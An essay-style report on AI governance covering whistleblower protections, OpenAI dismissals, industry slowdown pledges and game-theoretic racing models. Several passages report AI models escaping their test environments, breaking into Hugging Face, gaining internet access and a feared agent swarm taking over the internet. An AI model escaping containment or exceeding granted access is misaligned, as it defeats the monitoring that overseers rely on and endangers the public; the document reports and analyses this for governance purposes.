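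Some critics suspect that AI companies want rules that would keep competitors out. Scott (2026), in *Big Tech’s Debate Over “Open” and “Safe” AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned*, argues that government-backed pacing could make a few companies indispensable to defining the dangers and writing the rules. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, responds to the general charge that AI companies' warnings are a ploy. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power.

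Alexander's evidence is good reason to believe that the warnings are sincere. It does not address Scott's concern, because sincere people can still write rules that suit their own companies. Independent evaluators and a wider group of rule-writers would address it better.

Whether an employee petition can influence a government is also uncertain. One reader of Mowshowitz's article commented that such letters work when they pressure management, as when OpenAI's staff demanded Altman's return, and compared this letter to physicists' unsuccessful appeals against nuclear weapons. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, found such letters very useful because they help officials justify considering more options.

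The hardest objection is that China might not slow down. When chief executives called for a slowdown in September, Trump said he wanted to keep the American lead, and Beijing accused the executives of "fearmongering", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Neither response rules out developing the tools, but they would be useful only if both countries trusted them. The protein designers had an easier task, because a country does not fall behind when its scientists buy DNA from a supplier that screens orders. At least six of their 186 signers work at Chinese institutions.

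## Raising concerns, refusing work and whistleblowing

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* were commenting on a whole industry, and most of them worked for companies that endorsed the petition. A researcher who thinks one project is too dangerous has a harder task, because the employer has already decided to go ahead with it. The ACM Code may require the researcher to blow the whistle if leaders do not act, but it gives little guidance on how.

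### The steps open to a researcher

A researcher can take any of six steps, or several of them in turn.

| Step | What it can achieve | What it may cost the researcher | What it risks disclosing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal report | A quick fix by people who can change the project | Usually little, though managers may start to see the researcher as an obstacle | Nothing outside the company |
| Refusal to do the work | A delay, and a signal to colleagues | The job, or any influence over the project | Nothing |
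| Contact with an outside evaluator | An expert opinion from outside the company | Dismissal, if the company thinks the researcher shared too much | Test results, security gaps, the abilities of unreleased models |
| Report to an authority | An investigation or an order to stop | Legal fees, and retaliation that is hard to prove | Trade secrets, though officials can keep them confidential |
| Resignation | Attention and credibility | Salary, shares and access to information | Nothing by itself |
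| Public warning | Pressure from the public and lawmakers | Future jobs, and perhaps a lawsuit | Whatever the warning contains, to attackers as well as the public |

It usually makes sense to raise a concern inside the company first, because the people who receive it can change the project and may know of a safeguard that the researcher has overlooked.

Refusing work is riskier, since most American employers can legally dismiss someone for turning down lawful work. A refusal can still delay a dangerous project, but if the researcher gives no reason, the danger goes unreported. A written explanation helps because the next person assigned the work can read it.

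Unlike colleagues, an authority can force a company to answer questions. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53* describes an open letter in which former OpenAI employees and independent experts urged the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the company's plan to restructure as a for-profit. After talks with both offices, OpenAI revised the plan so that its non-profit parent kept control. The letter was one of several pressures on the company, but it went to officials who already had legal power over the restructuring. Few officials have comparable power over a decision to train or release a model.

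### Warnings that executives did not act on

Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the company's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times investigation reprinted by The Straits Times. They were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Marcus (2026), in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*, reproduces the executives' answer that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company added no security protocols. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI also missed, or failed to act on, several signs that its models were escaping their test environments.

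According to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times investigation, an OpenAI spokesman responded that the company takes every safety report seriously, has internal channels for raising concerns, and knows it must improve faster. Independent security researchers told the Times that OpenAI had at first dismissed their reports too, including one about a flaw that exposed employees' internal messages.

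The emails show that the warning reached people who could have acted on it. They do not prove that better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, though it would probably have helped. When another model gained internet access in September, OpenAI's monitors caught it quickly. The case also does not show how often internal reports fail, because a warning that leads to a quiet fix rarely becomes news.

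Raising a concern above one's manager has its own risks. In *OpenAI #8*, Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) summarises an interview with Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wrote a memo about protecting model weights from foreign spies. Aschenbrenner said that he shared it with the board after a major security incident, and that the human resources department gave him an official warning for doing so. OpenAI later fired him. If his account is accurate, the company's governance had a serious fault, since directors cannot oversee safety if employees may not write to them about it.

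### Dangers that break no law

In the United States, the law often does not protect employees who report a concern to the government after getting nowhere inside the company. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that there is no single federal whistleblower law. Private-sector workers have protections tied to particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as the financial misconduct that led Congress to act after Enron collapsed and again after the 2008 crisis. Most state laws protect only people who report a violation of the law, though New York is an exception.

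Suppose tests show that a model can help a novice plan an attack on a water supply, and the company intends to release it with weak filters. In most places no law forbids the release. An employee who alerts the government would be reporting a danger, not an offence, so the employer could often dismiss them without breaking any whistleblower law.

The same problem arises with voluntary commitments. An employee who reports that a company ignored its own safety framework is not reporting a legal violation unless a law makes the framework binding. Medicine and aviation have had decades to turn known dangers into legal duties, whereas AI researchers often discover dangers before legislators know about them.

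### The "Right to Warn" letter

Companies can also use contracts to keep people quiet. In 2024, OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, promising never to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher there, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues say he risked losing nearly $2 million. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised for the terms and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares.

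In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 others published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* counts 11 signers from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, including both current and former employees. Six withheld their names. They asked AI companies to make four promises:

- to stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risk
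- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body
- to let employees discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets
- not to punish people who disclose confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate was needed and that it already had an anonymous hotline. The fourth promise was the most contentious, because it would let an employee decide when the other channels had failed.

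Platformer objected that the signers accused OpenAI of recklessness without giving many details. The objection is partly fair, because they could have described the kinds of failure they had seen without revealing technical secrets. But confidentiality agreements were what they were complaining about, and anyone still bound by one had good reason to be vague. The letter probably had its main effect on legislation. Within a year, members of Congress and the California legislature had proposed protections written for AI workers.

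Former employees also described limits on research. Fortune (2024) quotes Kokotajlo as describing a "chilling effect" at OpenAI on people trying to publish work about the risks of human-level AI. Miles Brundage, one of the three researchers who proposed the 2019 definition of responsible AI development, left the company in October 2024. According to Fortune (2024), he said that OpenAI had placed increasingly restrictive limits on what he could publish and that warnings from industry are "often dismissed as hype". Someone who leaves may therefore become more credible, but they no longer have access to new evidence.

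### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic and leaving the industry. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He argued that the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure to compete, though he did not call it fake. He also argued that private companies should not decide by themselves whether to build self-improving AI.

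Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He was making a forecast and did not report misconduct or reveal trade secrets, so a whistleblower law would have had little to protect.

Coxon's resignation was more persuasive because it was costly. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He also owned shares in OpenAI, so he stood to lose money if his warning led to rules that made AI companies less valuable.

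A colleague's support helped too. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was right and put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". The 10% figure is a personal estimate that nobody can check. The statement about the plan is stronger evidence, because Hubinger's job was to know whether there was one.

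Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), an Associated Press report in Fortune. Anthropic had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Sceptics have long suspected that such warnings are meant to make AI products seem powerful, but Coxon denied that his was a marketing stunt.

Within days, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, called for urgent action, as Solender (2026) reports in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Their ideas ranged from a compulsory "kill switch" in AI systems to a special committee on AI. Senator Bernie Sanders said he and Representative Greg Casar would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. They introduced it later that month, but it has not become law. House Republican leaders showed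 no sign of urgency, and one senior Democrat said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", adding that extreme predictions usually damage the credibility of those who make them.

The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon with uniting three senators, Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune, behind a bill on safety testing. That claim needs caution, because Solender's fuller account from the day before mentions no such bill, and senators seldom draft one in four days. The effect on New York City is easier to trace. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the city council's speaker asked Coxon to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of large AI companies, at a hearing on a package of AI bills.

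The resignation quickly drew lawmakers' attention but has led to little legislation so far. In September, many Democrats told Axios that they would take up the issue in 2027 if they won a majority in either house.

### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident independently. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a program manager.

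In a statement quoted by CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI said of the researchers it fired, "a thorough investigation found they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It also said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company described a pattern of violations but did not disclose the specific reasons or link the dismissals to METR.

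The three researchers gave their side in a letter on 8 October and in separate posts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that the reason was the way he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said that the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it once she no longer needed it.
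- Balesni believed that the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. According to the letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them.

They also denied leaking concerns about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model to The Information, a technology news site.

Both accounts could be partly true. People can break a rule on sharing information while doing valuable safety work, and a company can enforce such a rule only against people it finds inconvenient. To tell which happened, an independent reviewer would need to see the messages and know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same policy. The company may have good reasons to keep a personnel file private, but that leaves the public with only the two sides' accounts.

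The dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up, whichever side is right. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the researchers feared that communications about their dismissals had deterred open disagreement on safety. They also worried that OpenAI would use the case to limit outside evaluators' access. Nobody has measured whether employees have become more reluctant to speak. But employees who do not know what was allowed will probably say less than they are allowed to, and OpenAI could help by publishing clear rules on what they may tell an approved evaluator.

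### What the law protects

California already has a law on this, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), and Congress is considering one.

| | California's SB 53 | Proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act | European Union rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 | Cover breaches of the AI Act from August 2026 |
| Whom they protect | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | AI company employees; a similar proposal in a defence bill adds contractors | Employees, contractors, former employees and job applicants |
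| What people may report | A catastrophic danger or a violation of the act | A "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law | A breach of EU law in listed areas, including the AI Act |
| Where they may report it | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or people in the company with authority over them or over the problem | The government or the company | Company channels and public authorities; in some cases, the public |

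Unlike most whistleblower laws, SB 53 protects some reports of danger even when no law has been broken. The danger must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. A flaw that might let criminals steal $300 million would not qualify. The OpenAI employees who worried about a gap in monitoring would have needed reasonable cause to believe that it could lead to a disaster on that scale.

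The definition of a protected employee is also narrow. It excludes contractors and may exclude an engineer who discovers a danger while speeding up a training run. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

"Illusion" seems too strong a word for the people the act does cover. The act bans contracts that stop them from making a protected report, and it requires large developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. That rule matters because retaliation is hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom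 OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it fired her for sex discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further. An employee would need only a reasonable belief that there is a "substantial and specific danger". That standard has covered federal government employees for decades, and courts have applied it without requiring an imminent catastrophe. The bill would also stop companies from using clauses signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed almost the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. Even so, Coxon's warning about the whole industry might well have been too general to meet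 the standard.

In Europe, a 2019 directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields, and the AI Act extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act. Companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel. People may also go directly to the authorities, and the European AI Office has run an anonymous reporting tool since November 2025. They may go public if earlier reports led to no proper action within the time limits, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent danger to the public. If an employer penalises someone after they make a report, it must prove that it had other grounds for doing so.

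The directive covers only breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. An employee who reports that a company has ignored such a risk may therefore be reporting a breach. European law would probably be much less useful to someone dismissed in San Francisco, where many of the leading developers are based.

None of these laws clearly protects a private conversation with an outside evaluator such as METR, which is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Companies could protect these conversations by naming approved evaluators in their employment contracts.

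### The case for confidentiality

Companies have serious reasons to restrict what employees say. Some safety information is dangerous to disclose. An attacker could learn from a detailed report on how a model helps with biological weapons, and the weaknesses in internet cryptography that Anthropic and OpenAI found would be far more harmful if an employee posted the method online. An employee may also be mistaken, or may not know that another team has already fixed the problem.

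OpenAI says its work depends on "a high degree of trust", according to a statement quoted by ABC News. If executives expect leaks, they are likely to share information with fewer people, and safety teams may lose access. A norm that excused every leak could therefore leave those teams less informed about dangers.

These arguments support keeping technical details secret, but they do not justify silence about the existence of a danger. Nor do they justify non-disparagement agreements, which can forbid criticism based entirely on public facts. They are also weak arguments against confidential reports to the government. Since 2016, American trade secret law has let people disclose secrets in confidence to officials to report a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend that permission to reports of serious dangers that are still legal.

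Coxon showed that a researcher can warn the public without revealing secrets. But the warning gave lawmakers no new evidence to examine, and Platformer had made much the same complaint about the 2024 letter. A confidential channel would avoid this problem by letting someone with the right expertise see the details while keeping them from attackers.

### What a norm of speaking up needs

Fear of dismissal can keep a whole group from reporting a danger. Suppose ten employees know about a danger and each has an independent 30% chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%. If seeing a colleague dismissed cuts each person's chance to 5%, the chance of at least one report falls to 40%. On a secret project known to only two people, the same change cuts the chance of at least one report from 51% to 10%.

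Whistleblower protection should cover anyone who learns of a danger through their work, including contractors and engineers outside the safety team. It should apply when they reasonably believe the danger is serious, even if no law has been broken and they turn out to be wrong. Knowingly false reports and careless publication of dangerous details should remain punishable, or companies will have good reason to oppose the protection.

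Reports also need to reach someone who can understand them and act. The two employees who warned OpenAI's executives already had a way to report their concerns, but the executives wanted the tests finished on time. An outside authority with technical staff and the power to delay a test would not have had the same deadline. Inside the company, requiring executives to answer safety warnings in writing and send the board a copy would at least make the warnings harder to ignore.

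Companies can adopt that rule now, stop using non-disparagement agreements, and give dismissed employees written reasons. But a company that wants to punish a critic can waive its own rules, so an outside body has to decide disputes about retaliation. Colleagues can publicly support a warning, as Hubinger did, though they can't restore a lost job or order a company to open its files.

It is too early to tell whether SB 53 has made people more willing to report. From 2027, California's attorney general must publish an annual summary of reports from protected employees, with identifying details removed. Few reports could mean that there is little to report or that people are still afraid, so the state should also survey AI workers anonymously about concerns they didn't report.

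## How competition weakens voluntary restraint

Executives who take safety warnings seriously may still hesitate to act on them if a rival would use the delay to overtake their company. This is a collective action problem: every company would be better off if all of them held back, but each gains by going ahead. This problem was the main subject of the 2019 paper in which Askell and colleagues defined responsible AI development.

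Drug companies also want to reach the market first, yet they don't routinely race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible reason is that regulators, courts and customers already make them pay for much of the harm an unsafe product does. Those pressures are weaker in AI, so a developer's restraint depends more on what it expects its competitors to do.

### A game with two companies

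Two hypothetical companies, A and B, are building similar models. Every quarter, each chooses to be careful or careless. Being careful means testing thoroughly and delaying a release if the tests go badly. The table shows each company's quarterly gain in arbitrary units, with A's gain first.

| | B is careful | B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A is careless | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

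Whatever B does, A gains more by being careless. If B is careful, A gains 5 instead of 3, and if B is careless, A gains 1 instead of nothing. B faces the same choice. In this situation, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma, both end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by being careful.

But the companies will meet again next quarter, so carelessness now may hurt them later. Suppose each company is careful until it notices the other being careless, and is always careless after that. Let *T* = 5 be a company's gain when it is careless and its rival is careful, *R* = 3 its gain when both are careful, and *P* = 1 its gain when neither is. Let *q* be the chance per quarter that a company notices its rival's carelessness. Let *d* be the weight a company puts on the next quarter, so that with *d* = 0.9, a gain of 1 next quarter is worth 0.9 today.

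If A is careless for one quarter, it gains an extra *T* − *R* at once. With probability *q*, B notices, and A then gets *P* instead of *R* in every later quarter. The value today of that loss is

(*R* − *P*)(*d* + *d*² + *d*³ + …) = (*R* − *P*) × *d*/(1 − *d*).

Restraint holds if the expected loss is at least as large as the immediate gain:

*q*(*R* − *P*) × *d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *T* − *R*.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* and collecting the terms in *d* gives

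*d* ≥ (*T* − *R*) / ((*T* − *R*) + *q*(*R* − *P*)).

A company that plans to stay careless until its rival notices faces the same choice each quarter, so the same condition applies.

| Temptation (*T*) | Chance of noticing (*q*) | Smallest *d* at which restraint holds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 25% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 100% | 0.75 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.92 |

Verification helps because a company that expects its rival to detect a breach must weigh a quick gain against losing a profitable truce. A smaller prize for being first also helps because it reduces the gain from breaking the truce. Either can partly make up for a lack of patience. In the original game, a company with *d* = 0.9 will hold back even if its rival has only an 11% chance of noticing a breach, whereas one with *d* = 0.6 needs that chance to be 67%, and below 0.5 no amount of verification is enough.

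A company may also put little weight on the future because it thinks the race is nearly over. If it would normally weight the next quarter at 0.95, but sees a 30% chance that somebody will have won for good by then, its *d* falls to about 0.67. It would then break a truce that its rival could check only 25% of the time. Askell and colleagues similarly argue that very fast progress could make a long series of encounters more like a single one.

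### Five factors and four strategies

If the game lasts a single quarter, A does better by being careless even if it is certain that B will be careful, so trust does not help. Trust can matter if customers or courts punish a company that cuts corners while its rival does not. Suppose this lowers *T*, the payoff for cutting corners in that case, from 5 to 2. If A believes that B will be careful with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 3*p* from being careful and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from being careless, so being careful is better whenever *p* is above 50%.

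Askell and colleagues name five factors that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four change how much trust a company needs to cooperate. The last column of the table starts from this milder game and changes one number at a time.

| Factor | What it means | Change to the game | Trust A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High trust | A expects B to be careful | *p* rises | Still 50%, but A is more likely to have it |
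| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both are careful | 3 becomes 4 | 33% |
| Low exposure | A loses little by being careful alone | 0 becomes 0.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A gains little by being careless alone | 2 becomes 1 | 33% |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither is careful | 1 becomes 0.5 | 33% |

In this example, reducing a careful company's loss by half a unit encourages restraint as much as raising the shared reward by a whole unit. This is because a company that doubts its rival thinks mostly about what happens if the rival isn't careful.

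They also propose four strategies for changing these numbers:

- Correct mistaken beliefs, such as the belief that companies can safely ignore security risks or that their interests conflict more than they do.
- Work together on shared problems, for example by building datasets for safety research. Joint solutions can make care cheaper, and each company learns what the others are working on.
- Open up more of the development process, by explaining release decisions or letting outsiders into the laboratory. Companies can do this in small steps, each waiting for the other to match it, so that neither risks much at any stage.
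- Reward high standards and penalise low ones, through public praise and criticism, money, the law, or early access to the newest computing hardware.

Correcting beliefs is the weakest of these remedies if carelessness really is profitable, because an executive with accurate beliefs about the original game would still be careless in any single quarter. Openness and incentives change the game. Askell and colleagues expect well-designed incentives to improve all five factors at once.

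### Close races and hostile rivals

*Racing to the Precipice*, a 2016 paper by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a single race to build an extremely powerful AI. Each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. The team with the best combination of skill and speed wins, and its precautions determine the chance of disaster.

Teams competing to develop AI have an incentive to skimp on safety to finish first. Extra teams can make this worse, and so can enmity, meaning how much each team would hate to see another win. Askell and colleagues note that a team in the lead takes more risks when a competitor is close behind.

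Competition weakens voluntary restraint because a company that takes precautions can lose its lead to a rival that skips them. Suppose that skipping every precaution saves six months. A company nine months ahead can take all its precautions and still finish first. If it is only two months ahead, a rival that skips every precaution could beat it by four months, so to be sure of finishing first, the company has to skip more than four months of its own safety work.

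In the paper's race model, the danger also increases as teams know more about each other's capabilities and their own. This is consistent with the case for verification, which relies on a different kind of information. In the two-company game, each company finds out whether its rival has been careful, while in the race model it finds out how far ahead or behind it is. An outside evaluator could confirm that a company had run its safety tests without telling competitors how capable its next model was.

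### Promises with penalties

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) examines whether companies could solve the problem by making promises. It models a short race between two teams for a large prize. In each round, each team acts either safely or unsafely. Acting unsafely is cheaper and faster, but the team may suffer a disaster and lose everything it has gained. Teams tend to copy whichever strategy has earned the most.

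If unsafe teams work *s* times as fast as safe ones, the result depends on the risk of disaster. With *s* = 1.5, there are three ranges:

| Risk of disaster | What is best for the two teams together | What teams end up doing |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Unsafe work | Unsafe work |
| 33% to 78% | Safe work | Unsafe work |
| Above 78% | Safe work | Safe work |

Unsafe development is a collective action problem only when the risk of disaster is between 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*), where *s* is the speed of unsafe teams relative to safe ones. Two unsafe teams progress 1.5 times as fast but keep their gains only if there is no disaster, so the lower limit is one in three. Above that, the extra speed no longer makes up for the risk.

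Han and colleagues then let teams promise each other before the race that they will work safely. The promise takes effect only if both agree. A team that refuses can take risks without penalty, but a team that promises and then works unsafely may face a punishment that slows it down. Either the other team imposes the punishment, which slows that team too, or an outside institution does. Teams that are willing to promise will work safely only if the other team has also promised, so a team that refuses cannot exploit their caution.

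In the middle range, this arrangement produced much more safe work than punishment alone. It also avoided discouraging fast work where the risk was low, as punishing every unsafe team did. But the promises worked only if the other team or an institution enforced them, and most voluntary commitments in AI lack enforcement.

The argument against over-regulation is less convincing because the model counts only the teams' own gains and losses. With *s* = 1.5, a 30% risk of disaster counts as worth taking, though people living nearby would probably disagree. As more teams compete, the range in which they choose safety without outside pressure disappears.

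### The promises of September 2026

The theory suggests that a company will make a promise alone if keeping it would be only a small disadvantage when rivals don't follow, but if the disadvantage would be large, it will promise only on condition that they do. The events of autumn 2026 largely fit this.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay that took its theme from the petition *Pacing the Frontier*. He argued that the growth of AI capabilities had to slow because of AI's growing ability to build its own successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of AI agents like the one behind that attack, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. Under his proposal, companies would continue training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would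 confirm that they had.

The plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself to the first step alone. *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops. That is a serious concession, but it need not delay a model. The demanding part of the plan, slower progress, depends on what other companies do. Starting with evaluators makes sense because they make it more likely that someone notices a broken promise, and the later steps would be hard to trust without them.

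Sam Altman agreed the same day and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators access too. SpaceXAI's Elon Musk replied "Dario is right" (Berkowitz, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*). Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also endorsed the essay. The four biggest laboratories all backed a slower pace within nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). But neither Musk nor Hassabis announced a commitment like Anthropic's (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

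Altman's reply is a good example of the gradual exchange that Askell and colleagues recommend, in which one company opens up a little and another matches it. The endorsements are much weaker evidence of restraint, because a company can make one while intending to carry on as before. The gap narrowed with government involvement on 29 September, when Google and SpaceXAI joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Nvidia in signing an accord with President Trump that provides for independent external auditors.

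It is harder to tell whether anyone slowed down because of the essay. OpenAI paused training later that month, but only after one of its models had gained internet access, which was reason enough to pause even without the essay.

The rewards for speed also remained. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026) lists competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and Trump's opposition as obstacles. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to go public, though OpenAI said it would not do so this year while it worked on safety. Two days after the essay, Trump told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). In the terms of the game, he was claiming that *T* is very large. A company that agrees with him will need far better verification before it holds back.

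Some critics doubted Amodei's motive, including the venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya, who accused him of making a case to stop open source and concentrate power in Anthropic. A limit on how fast companies may improve their models would tend to preserve the leader's advantage, while a ceiling on capability would stop the leader first and let others catch up. Amodei's second step mainly concerns the rate of progress, so companies behind the leader have some reason to be suspicious even if he is sincere.

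### The subscribers' lawsuit

Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, largely through public statements on 12 September, and that slower progress would make subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide.

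Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, objects to leaving AI safety to "private self-serving agreements" between powerful companies. His clients do not object to companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Amodei had anticipated the legal problem and suggested that the government "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman thought OpenAI could begin without a waiver.

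Antitrust law exists partly to stop companies from solving some collective action problems. Askell and colleagues give the example of a price war, which benefits customers even though all the sellers would like to end it. A race to cut safety is different because it can harm customers and bystanders. They stress that companies can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else.

By that reasoning, a shared standard for testing should be easier to defend than a limit on the rate of progress, which restricts competition in research itself. The subscribers would also have to prove that an agreement existed, and four executives expressing similar opinions on one day may not amount to one. The suit could do damage even if it fails, because company lawyers might tell researchers to stop discussing safety plans with competitors. Each company would then know less about what the others are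 doing and have less reason to trust them.

### A ceiling on capability

In November, OpenAI proposed a more specific agreement. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for limits across the industry, with perplexity as the shared measure. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*.

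Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would have to put safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew and people's own abilities improved. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future. They called this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make", in a passage Faisal (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*.

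Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's uncertainty about the next word is, on average, equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely words, so lower scores are better. Perplexity is attractive as a common measure because it is a single number that companies could calculate on the same texts.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can make a model much better at a task such as programming without making it better at predicting text, so a company that had reached the ceiling could keep improving its model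 and stay within the rules.

These objections matter because a limit's effectiveness depends on the chance of noticing a breach. If perplexity revealed only a quarter of breaches, the companies in the two-company game would need a *d* of 0.8 instead of 0.5. Adding tests of practical tasks would help reveal more breaches.

If Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman are right, publishing the figures may also lead a company to take more risks when it learns that its rival is just behind. The companies could instead give their results to an independent body that announces only whether each is within the limit. Even so, the two companies are now arguing about how to measure a limit, which is progress since September, when the proposals included no agreed measure.

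### Where the models fail

Real companies differ from the players in these games in several ways, some of which make restraint harder. One is that there are more than two companies. If each of five rivals independently has a 90% chance of keeping a promise, the chance that all five keep it is only 59%.

Askell and colleagues admit that their model is too simple, since companies can invest more or less in safety, may be careless without meaning to, and may not be able to tell whether a rival has kept an agreement. The dispute over OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex was about this last problem.

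Mistaken accusations can also end restraint. In the two-company game, restraint ends for good the first time one company concludes that the other has been careless. With a 5% chance of a false alarm each quarter, a truce between two perfectly careful companies has a 34% chance of collapsing within two years. Askell and colleagues suggest some forgiveness, so that one misunderstanding does not lead to escalating distrust. Too much forgiveness would again let companies be careless with little consequence, so they would need a way to investigate an accusation before reacting to it.

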